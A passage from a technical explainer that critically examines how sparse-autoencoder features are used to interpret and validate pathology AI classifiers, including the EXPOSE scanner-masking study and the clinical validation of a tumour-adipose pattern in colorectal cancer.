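Ablation can produce feature values that may not correspond to any tissue. Setting a lymphocyte feature to zero leaves the features for plasma cells and swollen vessels unchanged, although inflamed tissue without lymphocytes may be rare or nonexistent. A linear classifier can still compute a logit from the edited values, but it isn't the logit that the patient would have had without the lymphocytes.

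Builders can check how unusual an edited embedding is by measuring its distance to the nearest embedding of a real patch from another patient. If that distance is much larger than it is for unedited patches, they shouldn't interpret the new prediction as being about tissue.

A more direct approach is to change the image, run the foundation model and SAE on it again, and recompute the prediction. This tests the response of the whole pipeline to tissue. For a linear classifier with mean pooling, it also shows how much of that response runs through the feature. If we change the patches in a set $S$, and $h'_{pk}$ is the new activation of feature $k$ on patch $p$, the logit changes by

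$$\Delta s = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p\in S}\sum_k w_k\,(h'_{pk}-h_{pk}).$$

Suppose we remove the lymphocytes from 100 of a slide's 1,000 patches. The lymphocyte feature has weight 1.5, and its activation falls by 2 on each of those patches, which lowers the logit by 0.3. If the logit falls by 0.5 in total, the other 0.2, which ablating the lymphocyte feature would have missed, comes from other features that responded to the edit.

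*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, in photographs, removing image regions affected the classifier much more than suppressing the corresponding feature. Suppressing a feature at its most active location lowered the correct class's logit by only 0.007 on average, compared with 0.098 for suppressing it across the whole image. The study concludes that the classifier's evidence is spread over several features and locations. It measured both drops from the prediction on the SAE's reconstruction to exclude the effect of reconstruction error. Pathology studies that pass edited codes through a decoder should use the same baseline.

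Covering part of a slide image with grey squares makes it look unlike real tissue, which is one reason to use a generator that can draw a realistic replacement.

### Does the generator add tissue of its own?

Kim and colleagues added generated images because they found top patches insufficient in complex tissue. They trained Emb2Img, a diffusion model that gradually turns random noise into a patch that fits a given embedding. They generate a series of images by raising one feature and holding the others fixed, so the images should differ in only one respect. As a lymphocyte feature is raised, the images show more lymphocytes.

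The series were most useful for two features that ranked highest in a classifier for *EGFR* mutations in lung cancer, because they revealed a difference that the top patches alone hadn't made clear. The top patches for both features showed hobnailing, in which epithelial cells bulge. When the team raised the first feature, the generated images showed hobnailing glands and the connective tissue around them. Raising the second mainly changed the epithelial lining, whose cells became longer, darker and more malignant.

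The connective tissue in the first series has at least three possible explanations. The feature may respond to connective tissue as well as to glands. Its direction in embedding space may include connective tissue even if its activation doesn't depend on it. Or the generator may have added connective tissue because it usually surrounds hobnailing glands in the training images. Emb2Img was trained on the same collection of patches as the SAE, and it uses a setting that strengthens the embedding's influence on the image, which could exaggerate whatever usually accompanies a feature.

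Holding the other features fixed doesn't prevent this, because it only fixes the numbers that go into the generator. The preprint doesn't describe running the generated images through the foundation model again, which is the step that would reveal unwanted changes. Builders could test for them as follows:

1. Generate a patch from its original embedding and another from the edited embedding, starting from the same random noise.
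2. Run both through the foundation model and the SAE.
3. Check whether the intended feature rose, and compare its change with the changes in all other features.
4. Find real patches that have hobnailing without much connective tissue, and others with connective tissue but no hobnailing, and compare the feature's activation on the two groups.

If the features for connective tissue rise in step 3 but step 4 shows that the feature responds to hobnailing alone, the extra tissue is a side effect of the edit. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) gives a way to express the comparison in step 3 as a single number. Using a small artificial network, it divides the change in the intended output by the average change in all the others, so a value near 1 means the edit was no more specific than random damage.

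The same work points out that a feature can have the right direction and still fail to activate when its pattern is present. This matters for a sparse classifier because it receives the feature's activation, which the SAE computes with weights separate from the direction. A generated image shows only what the direction does to an embedding, so a feature can produce a convincing series of lymphocyte images and still miss many real lymphocytes.

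### Editing whole slides

*SCALE* does run its generated images back through the original foundation model and classifier. It looks for changes to a slide that would lead the classifier to a different diagnosis. For each change of class, such as normal to tumour, it picks the feature whose attention-weighted activation differs most between the two classes. It then edits the patches to which the classifier gives the most attention, starting with the highest. A diffusion model redraws these patches in overlapping windows so that new tissue joins smoothly with old.

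Unlike PICASSO, *SCALE* doesn't raise a single feature. Its developers tried this and often got unrelated changes or visible artefacts. They instead move a patch's whole sparse code towards the feature's prototype, the average code of its ten top patches. (This doesn't refute the PICASSO images, which came from a different SAE and generator.)

The developers tested nine class changes on 134 slides from 101 patients. The table gives the predicted probability of the new class. HPV stands for human papillomavirus.

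| Tissue and change | Share of patches edited | Probability of the new class |
|---|---|---|
| Colon, normal to tumour | About 6% | Close to 1 |
| Kidney, normal to tumour | About 25% | Close to 1 |
| Breast and lung, normal to tumour | 25% | About 0.9 |
| Head and neck, HPV-positive to negative | 50% | Close to 1 |
| Head and neck, HPV-negative to positive | 100% | About 0.7 |
| Prostate, Gleason pattern 4 to 5 | About 1% | Above 0.9 |

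The other two changes, from low-grade prostate patterns to 4 and to 5, needed more editing. Separately, on whole slides, the average probability of tumour rose from 0.02 to 0.72 after about 50 patches were edited and to 0.99 after about 140.

Six pathologists also judged 30 cases, two per case, without knowing which image was which. In 55 of the 60 assessments, they rated *SCALE*'s image as more plausible than those from two simpler methods, one of which raised a single feature. In 58 of 60, they found the edited image more typical of the intended class than the original. The classifiers responded to changes that pathologists could also recognise, so it is less likely that the generator changed the predictions only by adding invisible patterns. The comparison with simpler methods doesn't show, though, that the images would pass as real tissue.

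These results say less about any single feature. A prototype contains all the features of its ten patches, including any for stain or scanner, so the edit may have introduced the tint of the patches along with their glands. The feature was also chosen because it distinguishes the two classes, and any good tumour detector should react when more of the slide looks like tumour. *SCALE*'s random control changed which patches to edit but kept the same prototype. Two further controls would help to isolate the feature's effect:

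- Redraw the same patches from their original embeddings. This would show how much the generator alone changes the prediction, which is especially important where editing 1% of a slide is enough.
- Move the patches equally far towards the prototype of an unrelated feature. If the prediction changes as much, the chosen feature isn't the reason.

In one kidney region, moving the codes 40% of the way to the prototype raised the probability from 0.021 to 0.999. The chosen feature's average activation rose to 2.29, compared with 6.33 for the full move. The classifier therefore reacted well before the full move, which is reassuring because the prototype comes from the ten most extreme patches among 141 million.

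However, under the default settings, the published formulas give the prototype only about 9% of the weight in the embedding that guides the generator. If this is correct, the generator turned a small shift in the embedding into visibly different tissue and may have produced much of the change itself.

### What the tests show about the disease

All these tests measure how a classifier responds, which may differ from how a patient would respond to treatment. Kim and colleagues raised lymphocyte features in the tumour regions of breast cancer slides to imitate a therapy that infuses a patient's own T cells, and a survival model then predicted lower risk. This shows that the model associates lymphocytes with longer survival. The model would have predicted the same if lymphocytes were only a sign of a milder tumour and adding more of them did nothing for the patient.

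The statistics for this experiment also need checking. The preprint reports a cohort of 76 patients, a test statistic of U = 3,827 and a p-value of 4.35 × 10⁻³¹, but that statistic for two groups of 76 would give a p-value of about 0.0005. The test also treats the original and edited slides as independent groups, although they come from the same patients.

The hobnailing result goes further by relating the features to mutations found in patients. Across 530 patients with lung adenocarcinoma, the first feature had a correlation of 0.189 with *EGFR* mutation status and the second had a correlation of 0.330. These correlations are low partly because few patients have the mutation. If 15% had it and the activations were roughly normally distributed, the features would have AUROCs of about 0.65 and 0.76.

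However, the team trained the classifier on the mutation status of 60% of the patients in this collection, then chose features for their influence on it. Features chosen this way tend to correlate with the mutation in the training patients, partly by chance. The analysis appears to include those patients, so the correlations are probably too high. Among the 20% of patients reserved for testing (about 106 people), a correlation would have a standard error of about 0.1. A correlation of 0.330 would still be clearly above zero in that group, but 0.189 would be borderline.

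The correlations also involve the features, not hobnailing as a pathologist would score it. More direct evidence comes from a 2010 literature review, *Is the epidermal growth factor receptor status in lung cancers reflected in clinicopathologic features?*, which had already reported a significant association between *EGFR* mutations and the hobnail cell type. This casts doubt on the claim that the biomarker was "previously unrecognized", but it makes the finding more believable, since the method arrived at a pattern that pathologists had linked to the mutation by other means. Kim and colleagues say that hobnailing still needs validation in independent clinical cohorts.

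They also compared the features with gene expression at transcriptomics spots, which are small locations on a tissue section where a laboratory measures that expression. These are different from tissue microarray spots. The table lists some of the strongest correlations.

| Feature | Spots and patients | Correlated genes |
|---|---|---|
| Metastasis, first: tumour cells | 18,582 spots, 4 patients | *PIGR* (0.49) |
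| Metastasis, second: tumour cells and lymphocytes | The same | *C2orf72* (0.37) |
| *EGFR*, first | 7,505 spots, 2 patients | *CXCR4* (0.45), *MALL* (0.44), *CAPN8* (0.39) |
| *EGFR*, second | The same | *ACE2* (0.41), *PROX1* (0.41), *PCSK2* (0.40) |

These correlations help in naming the features. The genes that correlate with the first *EGFR* feature include several related to T-cell activation, which suggests that the feature is active in tissue with many immune cells. This and the connective tissue in the generated images are reasons to doubt that "hobnailing" fully describes the feature. The correlation with expression of the *EGFR* gene was 0.29, but a tumour can express the gene strongly without a mutation in it.

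The thousands of spots also come from very few people. Suppose the feature and a gene are unrelated within each of two patients, but one patient averages 1.7 SDs higher on both. With equally many spots per patient, pooling the spots gives a correlation of about 0.42, as high as any in the table for the second *EGFR* feature. Calculating the correlation within each patient would rule this out.

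## A worked case: predicting prostate cancer relapse across two scanners

In August 2026, Witte and colleagues released EXPOSE, a method that predicts prostate cancer relapse with a linear classifier on sparse features and tries to remove the features that depend on the scanner. The study covers most of the steps described so far, from training the SAE to printing panels for the largest weights. Its tables are detailed enough for readers to check several of its conclusions.

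### Scanner and hospital signals in embeddings

Embeddings contain information about the tissue and about how and where a laboratory made the slide. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, found hospital signatures in the embeddings of pathology foundation models and showed that these can lead to wrong predictions. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that embeddings cluster more strongly by medical centre than by tissue or cancer type. For nine of the ten models it compared, a classifier could identify the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025).

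*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026) tested 20 models and found weaknesses in all of them. It uses a robustness index based on the patches whose embeddings are closest to a given patch. If $SO$ is the number of neighbours with the same tissue class from other centres, and $OS$ the number with another class from the same centre, the index is

$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO+OS},$$

so a value of 1 means that tissue completely outweighs the centre. H0-mini, the model behind EXPOSE, averaged 0.814 over three datasets in tests by Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*.

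Hospitals differ in their patients and staining as well as their scanners, so these results don't show how much the scanner contributes. Filiot and colleagues found that in the embeddings of another model, Phikon-v2, three Dutch hospitals with the same type of scanner formed a single cluster, while two hospitals with other scanners each formed their own, which hints that the scanner matters. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) tested several models on specimens that were each scanned on multiple machines, and also found scanner bias.

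Filiot and colleagues plotted embeddings of the same tissue from seven scanners, using H-Optimus-0, the larger model from which H0-mini was distilled. The clouds of points had much the same shape and differed mainly in position, as if each scanner added a nearly constant vector $\delta$ to every embedding. In a linear classifier with mean pooling and weights $\theta$, such a vector adds $\theta\cdot\delta$ to every patient's logit. The AUROC on each scanner therefore stays the same, but the predicted risks change. If the scanner adds 0.5 to the logit, a risk of 30% becomes 41%, which could be enough to change a patient's treatment.

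*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), which introduces a method called SPECTRA, cites a study of identical slides in which the predicted probabilities shifted between scanners while the AUROC stayed largely stable.

Scanner information in an embedding isn't always harmful. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) identified the scanner from blood cell images with every model it tested, but how easily the scanner could be identified was almost unrelated to how much a model's performance fell on new datasets (rank correlation about −0.09). In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), the same prostate slides from three scanners mostly received identical grades. Average agreement, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect), was 0.905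 with the foundation model UNI and 0.929 with Virchow2. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that twelve pathology foundation models were consistently more robust than older convolutional networks. A study that removes scanner features therefore needs to show that they were causing errors.

### From tissue spots to two classifiers

Witte and colleagues used tissue microarray spots from men whose prostates had been surgically removed. They kept patients with at least five years of follow-up or a relapse within five years. Relapse included biochemical recurrence (a renewed rise in the blood marker PSA), unplanned further treatment, metastasis and death from prostate cancer.

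The main set contains 8,141 spots that the team scanned on an Aperio scanner and again on a 3DHistech scanner. Four further sets, all from the Aperio scanner, change one thing each: 8,181 spots come from another region of the prostate, and three sets of about 1,950 spots have thinner sections, thicker sections or a much longer staining time. (The paper gives a total of 24,588 images, but the six sets add up to 30,315.)

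The team cropped each image to its centre and reduced it to 5× magnification, leaving a square 256 pixels wide. That is about the size of one input image for a model like H0-mini, so the "patches" are probably the small squares into which the network divides a single image. If so, the activation of a patch in a panel may depend partly on tissue outside that patch, as in the fine activation maps of Zafeiriou and colleagues.

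To find the features that depend on the scanner, the team trained a linear classifier to predict the scanner from each spot's 3,840 average activations. Positive weights indicate the 3DHistech scanner, and negative weights the Aperio. The team then set the $k$ features with the highest positive weights to zero and trained the relapse classifier on Aperio images alone. The team tried 13 values of $k$ between 2 and 3,500.

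The table gives the test AUROC for relapse in percent, with the standard deviation over five random seeds. The dense classifier uses the H0-mini embeddings directly.

| Test set | Dense embeddings | All sparse features | 256 masked | 3,500 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aperio (training scanner) | 68.20 ± 0.26 | 69.20 ± 0.41 | 69.39 ± 0.35 | 69.23 ± 0.08 |
| 3DHistech | 68.58 ± 0.31 | 69.44 ± 0.39 | 69.75 ± 0.17 | 69.13 ± 0.16 |
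| Other prostate region | 65.38 ± 0.56 | 65.53 ± 0.76 | 65.83 ± 0.71 | 67.74 ± 0.11 |
| Thin sections | 60.48 ± 1.47 | 57.78 ± 0.48 | 57.80 ± 0.47 | 58.63 ± 0.15 |
| Thick sections | 58.17 ± 0.74 | 58.40 ± 1.48 | 58.44 ± 0.69 | 59.62 ± 0.17 |
| Long staining | 61.67 ± 1.09 | 61.79 ± 1.09 | 62.04 ± 0.58 | 62.67 ± 0.06 |
| Mean of the last four | 61.42 | 60.87 | 61.03 | 62.16 |

Witte and colleagues conclude that masking scanner features improves predictions on images made under other conditions. They report that masking worked best with 256 features for the two scanners used to train the SAE, but with 3,500 for the unseen preparations. They acknowledge that even with masking, the dense classifier still performed better on thin sections.

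### No loss of AUROC on the second scanner

The relapse classifier was trained without 3DHistech images, but its AUROC before masking was 69.44 on that scanner and 69.20 on the one used for training. The dense classifier also did slightly better on the 3DHistech scanner. There was therefore no drop in AUROC for masking to correct. We would expect this if the scanner mainly adds a constant to each logit, but the paper doesn't report how the predicted risks changed.

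Tissue preparation seems to matter much more. On thin, thick and long-stained sections, the AUROC was roughly 7 to 11 points lower than on the standard Aperio images. Those sets include only about a quarter as many spots, so some of the difference may be due to a different mix of patients. The team could check this by scoring the standard images of the same patients.

The SPECTRA study also found that staining had a larger effect than scanners. It tested whether seven foundation models could find the matching image of a piece of tissue among 256 candidates. The models succeeded 75% to 98% of the time when only the scanner differed, but 56% to 83% when the stain differed. However, the images with different stains came from neighbouring sections, which don't contain exactly the same cells.

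### Scanner features that show the same tissue

Because both scanners imaged the same spots, the scanner classifier couldn't succeed by learning that one scanner had seen more tumours. It had to use differences in how strongly the same tissue activated the features, which is why its top features have such similar panels for the two scanners. (Some of these features also respond to the background.)

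An invented example shows why a panel can't reveal such a difference. Suppose a gland feature's activations on Aperio images have a mean and standard deviation of 0.50, and every spot's activation is 20% higher on the 3DHistech. The spots rank in the same order on both scanners, so the two panels are identical. Even in a plot of all the activations, the two distributions would overlap heavily, and guessing the scanner from this feature would have an AUROC of only about 0.55.

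The difference becomes obvious if we compare the two scans of each spot. For spot $i$ and feature $j$, let

$$\Delta_{ij} = h_{ij}^{\text{3DHistech}} - h_{ij}^{\text{Aperio}}.$$

The tissue is the same in both terms, so the difference between them is the effect of the scan. In the example, $\Delta_{ij}$ is positive for every spot where the feature is active. Its mean and standard deviation are both 0.10, so the scanner's effect is one standard deviation, compared with less than a fifth of one when the pairs are ignored.

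Witte and colleagues used these paired differences to draw a map of all the features. They could also have ranked the features by the average paired difference divided by its standard deviation. This ranking would avoid masking a feature whose scanner weight is large only because it acts as a suppressor.

### Masking 256 features

With 256 features masked, the AUROC rose by 0.19 points on the Aperio and by 0.31 on the 3DHistech. The five runs with each setting had standard deviations of up to 0.41, so the Aperio increase is smaller than its standard error of about 0.24. The 3DHistech increase is about 1.6 times its standard error, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

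Those standard errors reflect only the variation between random seeds. They don't show how much the results would change with other patients, a distinction the SPECTRA study makes for its own results. The two main test sets in EXPOSE have about 1,220 spots each. If a quarter of them came from patients who relapsed (the paper doesn't give the share), an AUROC of 69% would have a standard error of about 1.8 points. On the sets with thin, thick or long-stained sections, which have about 290 test spots each, the standard error would be about 4 points.

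The uncertainty in the difference between two models is smaller, because both are scored on the same patients. Bootstrapping the patients and scoring both models on each resample would show how much smaller.

### Masking 3,500 features

Masking 3,500 features gave a larger improvement, raising the average on the four unseen preparations from 60.87 to 62.16, compared with 61.42 for the dense classifier. Removing scanner information is unlikely to explain this, because all four preparations and the relapse classifier's training images came from the same scanner, the Aperio.

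The mask also leaves a lot of scanner information. It removes the 3,500 features with the highest weights and keeps the 340 with the lowest, which are the strongest indicators of the Aperio. A feature that is stronger on the Aperio identifies the scanner just as well as one that is stronger on the 3DHistech. On validation patients, the gap between the two scanners grew from 0.48 points without a mask to 1.00 with this one.

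Witte and colleagues also tried two other ways of choosing the features to mask. The validation results allow a comparison of three different sets of 340 remaining features:

| Features kept | Aperio AUROC | 3DHistech AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,840 | 71.45 | 70.97 |
| 340 that point most to the Aperio | 71.44 | 70.44 |
| 340 that point most to the 3DHistech | 69.72 | 69.25 |
| 340 with the smallest scanner weights | 68.81 | 68.73 |

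The last row has the lowest scores, but it should have the highest if the relapse classifier worked best without scanner information. The low scores are also hard to reconcile with the team's map, where most features with large relapse weights have small scanner weights. One possible reason is that many features with small scanner weights are rarely or never active, so they carry little information about either the scanner or relapse.

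A simpler explanation for the improvement on unseen preparations is that the model had fewer features to overfit. The relapse classifier had only about 5,700 training spots for 3,840 features. Cutting the features to 340 gave it far fewer ways to fit peculiarities of those spots, and the smaller variation between runs suggests a more stable fit. The largest gain, 2.21 points, was on spots from another region of the prostate. These had the same scanner, section thickness and staining time as the training images, so reduced overfitting explains this gain better than the removal of a technical difference.

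Masking 3,500 random features and retraining the relapse classifier would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't report such a control for AUROC. The control would need more than five runs, because at two of the other mask settings the standard deviation on the Aperio jumped to about 7 and 14 points, which could happen if one of the five runs failed to train.

### How the team arrived at 3,500

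The validation results on the two scanners favour masking 256 features. The team's choice of 3,500 is based on test images from the unseen preparations, where it gave the best average AUROC. It was the largest number the team tried, so masking more might do better. If the team had chosen the number from the validation results, the average AUROC on the unseen preparations would have been 61.03, slightly below the dense classifier's 61.42.

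The published figures allow a fairer check. We can choose the number of masked features by the average result on three of the unseen preparations, then test it on the fourth. We get 3,500 whichever preparation we leave out, so the choice doesn't depend on one unusual set. But the splits assign each patient to the same group in every set, so the four test sets can share patients and chance errors. A hospital with a new preparation would also need relapse data from similar preparations to choose the number this way, and it may not have any.

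### Random masking in the embedding measure

Witte and colleagues do report random masking for their Domain Robustness Index (DoRI), which describes the neighbourhood of each spot in the space of sparse features. Let $\bar y$ be the average share of a spot's 20 nearest neighbours that have the same relapse label, and $\bar d$ the average share from the same set of images. With $Y$ labels and $D$ sets,

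$$\mathrm{DoRI} = \frac{\bar y - 1/Y}{1/Y} - \frac{\bar d - 1/D}{1/D}.$$

Masking features by scanner weight steadily raised the index, while masking the same number of random features changed it little up to about 1,000 features. This shows that the features ranked highest by scanner weight affect how spots cluster by scanner, which is close to what the team selected them for.

The index is weaker evidence about relapse. When the difference between scanners shrinks, the two scans of a spot move closer together and can become neighbours. Both scans share their patient's relapse label, so this can raise $\bar y$ even if the features separate patients with and without relapse no better than before. Excluding neighbours from the same patient would solve this problem.

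### Removing artefact features by hand

ProtoMIL, from *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, relies on people to find the unwanted features. Its developers trained an SAE with 2,048 features on CONCH embeddings of lymph node slides from Camelyon16 and prostate biopsies from PANDA. Only 74 features were ever active in 7.7 million patches, so the team could inspect all 74. With a pathologist's help, they looked at the ten patches, from a collection of 20,000, that activated each feature most strongly.

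Five features responded to artefacts. In the prostate model, three of the ten features with the largest average contributions had no diagnostic content and responded to blur or tissue borders. The team set the unwanted features to zero and retrained the classifiers.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon16 | 0.907 | 0.926 | 0.918 | 0.913 |
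| PANDA | 0.916 | 0.916 | 0.970 | 0.964 |

The models lost little by giving up these features. The higher accuracy on Camelyon16 amounts to two or three of the 129 test slides, and the AUROC fell slightly. The team didn't test the models on slides from an unseen hospital or scanner, so we don't know whether removing the features made them more reliable. (Kim and colleagues had such a test in their tissue-fold experiment, because they reversed the link between folds and tumours.)

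It is also unclear how much the blur and border features affected the original predictions. ProtoMIL computes one logit for tumour and one for normal tissue, and ranks features by their average contribution to each, so a feature that adds the same amount to both can rank high without changing any prediction.

Experts and scanner classifiers tend to find different problems. A pathologist shown EXPOSE's scanner features would see similar tissue in both panels and would probably keep the features. A scanner classifier would probably miss a feature for tissue folds, because a fold is part of the section and so appears in both scans. Builders who have paired scans can use both methods.

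Another option is to make the foundation model less sensitive to scanners and stains. Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to do this and raised H0-mini's robustness index from 0.814 to 0.868. The model's average correlation with measured gene expression improved from 0.396 to 0.408, but it did slightly worse on a set of patch-level tasks. Fine-tuning changes the embeddings, so explaining the classifier would require training a new SAE and naming its features.

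### What EXPOSE supports and how to settle the rest

EXPOSE provides good evidence that sparse features can predict relapse about as well as dense embeddings, except on thin sections. It also shows that 340 features can be enough, that a classifier trained on one scanner can rank patients equally well on another, and that some features respond more strongly to the same tissue on one scanner. It doesn't establish that masking scanner features makes relapse predictions more robust.

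The panels for relapse show coherent tissue structures, which the classifier may use to make its prediction. The team didn't ablate the top relapse features or report how much of the logit they account for, so this is unconfirmed.

| Open question | Additional run | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Would any small set of features do as well? | Mask 3,500 random, equally active features at least 100 times, retraining the relapse classifier each time | Whether the scanner-based mask beats at least 95% of the random ones on unseen preparations |
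| Does the mask remove scanner information? | Train a new scanner classifier on the 340 remaining features | An AUROC close to 0.5 |
| Does it matter which features remain? | Test the other two sets of 340 features on the unseen preparations, then repeat with a relapse classifier trained on the 3DHistech | Whether the features with the smallest scanner weights do best |
| Does masking help with a new scanner? | Scan some test spots on a third scanner | Better predictions than with all features or a random mask |
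| Does the relapse model need its top features? | Remove each one together with its correlated group, then retrain | A lasting fall in AUROC |

Only the third scanner requires new images. The team could also use the existing pairs to find out whether the scanner changes a patient's predicted risk. If $w_j$ is a feature's weight in the relapse classifier, the logits for the two scans of spot $i$ differ by

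$$\Delta s_i = \sum_j w_j\,\Delta_{ij}.$$

The mean of $\Delta s_i$ measures the shift that all spots share, and the standard deviation of $\Delta s_i$ measures how much the effect varies between spots. If masking helps, both should shrink relative to the spread of logits between patients.

If most of the difference is a shared shift, subtracting each scanner's average from every feature would correct it without removing any features. Rescaling features separately for each scanner corrected such a shift in the blood cell study, but Filiot and colleagues expect such corrections to remove only part of the scanner's effect in pathology.

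## Moving from the explanation to a clinical claim

Further runs of EXPOSE could show what its classifier relies on, but not whether the tissue in its panels matters for patients. To show that it does, researchers need a written definition of the pattern, people who score it without seeing the model's output, patients from another hospital, and adjustment for known risk factors. Pathologists have taken one machine-found pattern, small clusters of cancer cells next to fat in colorectal cancer, through most of these steps.

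### Finding the tumour-adipose feature

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) developed a survival model on slides from 3,652 cases of stage II or III cancer, all from the Medical University of Graz. For predicting death from the cancer within five years, the model had an AUROC of 0.698 on 1,239 other cases from the same years and 0.686 on 738 later cases.

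Known risk factors, such as tumour grade and spread to the lymph nodes, explained only 18% of the variance in the model's scores. To find tissue patterns that explained more, the team ran patches through a separate network, trained on everyday photographs to judge whether two images look alike. The team then sorted the embeddings of 100,000 patches into 200 clusters and calculated the percentage of each case's patches in each cluster. A linear regression on the 200 percentages explained 73% of the variance in the scores in the first test set and 80% in the second. Ten selected clusters explained 57% and 61%, respectively.

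The clusters explain the scores less directly than the features in a sparse linear classifier would, because the survival model never received the clusters as inputs. The team also fitted the regression separately in each test set, so the percentages don't show how well one fixed formula would work across test sets. One of the ten clusters contained out-of-focus regions, mostly of low-grade tumour, and was associated with lower risk scores. This cluster may help explain the scores, but blur is not a plausible sign of a less aggressive tumour.

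The cluster with the highest risk scores showed moderately to poorly differentiated tumour cells (cells that have lost some or most of their resemblance to normal tissue) beside a substantial amount of fat. The team named it the tumour-adipose feature (TAF). Its patches had an average score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next cluster. The model averages its patch features before a final regression layer, so high-scoring patches should raise a case's score directly. The patch scores are therefore better evidence that the model uses the pattern than the regression is. The percentage of TAF patches alone predicted death from the cancer with AUROCs of 0.661 and 0.682, the second almost equal to the full model's.

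### Clusters and sparse features

The clustering method, k-means, assigns each patch to the cluster with the nearest centre. If $c(p)$ is the cluster of patch $p$, the value of cluster $k$ for a case with $P$ patches is

$$f_k = \frac{100}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \mathbf{1}[c(p)=k],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the patch belongs to cluster $k$ and 0 otherwise. This resembles a mean-pooled activation, except that every patch counts fully for one cluster and not at all for the other 199. An SAE can describe the same patch with a tumour feature, a fat feature and a lymphocyte feature, each with its own activation. The cluster percentages also add up to 100, so a case can't have more of one pattern without having less of another.

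A panel for a cluster usually shows its most typical members, the patches whose embeddings are closest to its centre, while a panel for a sparse feature shows extreme cases, the patches that activate it most strongly.

Clusters have an advantage over SAE features for a pattern like TAF, where tumour lies next to fat. Suppose one patient has ten patches that show tumour and fat together and ten that show only muscle, while another has ten that show only tumour and ten that show only fat. If an SAE has one feature for tumour and one for fat, both patients can have the same mean activations, and then a linear classifier can't distinguish them. It could detect tumour next to fat only if the SAE had learned a feature for the combination.

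### Teaching the pattern to people

Wulczyn and colleagues tested whether two pathologists and three other members of the team could recognise TAF. Each person studied 50 examples, half of them closest to the cluster's centre and half random, and practised on 50 more patches with feedback. They then judged 200 new patches, 100 of them from the cluster. The pathologists were right on 87.0% and 90.5%, and the others on 90.0% to 95.5%. The 100 patches from outside the cluster were sampled at random from tumour regions rather than chosen to resemble TAF, which probably made the task easier.

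Scoring a patient requires more than recognising a patch. In 2023, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues reported the first test of such scoring in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, using 258 consecutive colon cancer cases from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied the published examples and calibrated their judgements on other cases from the hospital. They then examined all tumour slides under an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes. Each independently scored TAF as absent, unifocal (in one place), multifocal (in several) or widespread, before resolving disagreements together.

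They initially agreed on 72% of cases across the four grades, and on 90% when the only question was whether TAF was widespread. Some of that agreement is luck, which Cohen's kappa removes:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two pathologists each called a random fifth of the cases widespread, they would agree on 68% of the cases, and an observed agreement of 90% would then give a kappa of 0.69. The published kappa is also 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.80. For comparison, L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas between 0.23 and 0.28 for lymphovascular invasion, an established risk factor, on the same kind of stain. But their two pathologists had trained together, and raters elsewhere may agree less.

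### Hazard ratios and what they adjust for

The Monza study compared survival with a Cox model, which describes a patient's rate of death at time $t$ as

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,\exp(\beta x + \gamma \cdot c),$$

where $x$ is 1 if the pattern is present and 0 if not, and $c$ contains the known risk factors. The hazard ratio $e^{\beta}$ compares the rates of death in patients with and without the pattern who have the same values of $c$. The first four rows of the table adjust only for stage. The last also adjusts for age, sex, grade, tumour type, lymphovascular invasion and location.

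| TAF score | Death from any cause, hazard ratio (95% interval) | Death from the cancer, hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Multifocal or widespread, against the rest | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |
| Unifocal, against absent | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Multifocal, against absent | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread, against absent | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |
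| Widespread, further adjustment | 1.79 (1.14–2.81) | 2.19 (1.01–4.75) |

The first row was the prespecified main analysis. The difference was significant for deaths from any cause but not for deaths from the cancer (P = 0.07). L'Imperio and colleagues describe the association as quantity-dependent, but all of it comes from widespread TAF, since the estimates for the two lower grades are at or below 1. Those estimates are imprecise, so the data are consistent with either a threshold or a gradual increase.

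Only 36 patients had a recorded death from the cancer, and the model in the last row estimates roughly ten coefficients from those deaths. The team had assumed a hazard ratio of 2.5 when planning the sample size, which was too optimistic.

Adjustment matters especially here because much of the fat lies outside the muscle of the bowel wall. Tumour cells beside fat may therefore only be a sign that the tumour has grown deep, which doctors already record as the T category. In an invented cohort, half the tumours are deep and half are shallow, and 40% of patients with deep tumours die within five years, compared with 20% of those with shallow ones. The pattern appears in 50% of the deep tumours and 10% of the shallow ones, and has no effect of its own on survival. About 37% of patients with the pattern would still die within five years, compared with 27% of those without it.

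Wulczyn and colleagues checked this by analysing T3 tumours separately, and the percentage of TAF patches was still associated with survival. The Monza study adjusted for stage but not for T category, although the team reports that TAF had prognostic value across T categories. The study also didn't adjust for tumour budding (single cells or tiny groups that break away at the tumour's edge), and 67% of patients had no result for mismatch repair, a molecular marker.

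The Monza cohort nevertheless supports a claim that the original study couldn't establish, because its patients came from another hospital and the analysis didn't require the model. The hobnailing pattern that Kim and colleagues linked to *EGFR* mutations has not yet passed such a test.

### The definition turned out to matter

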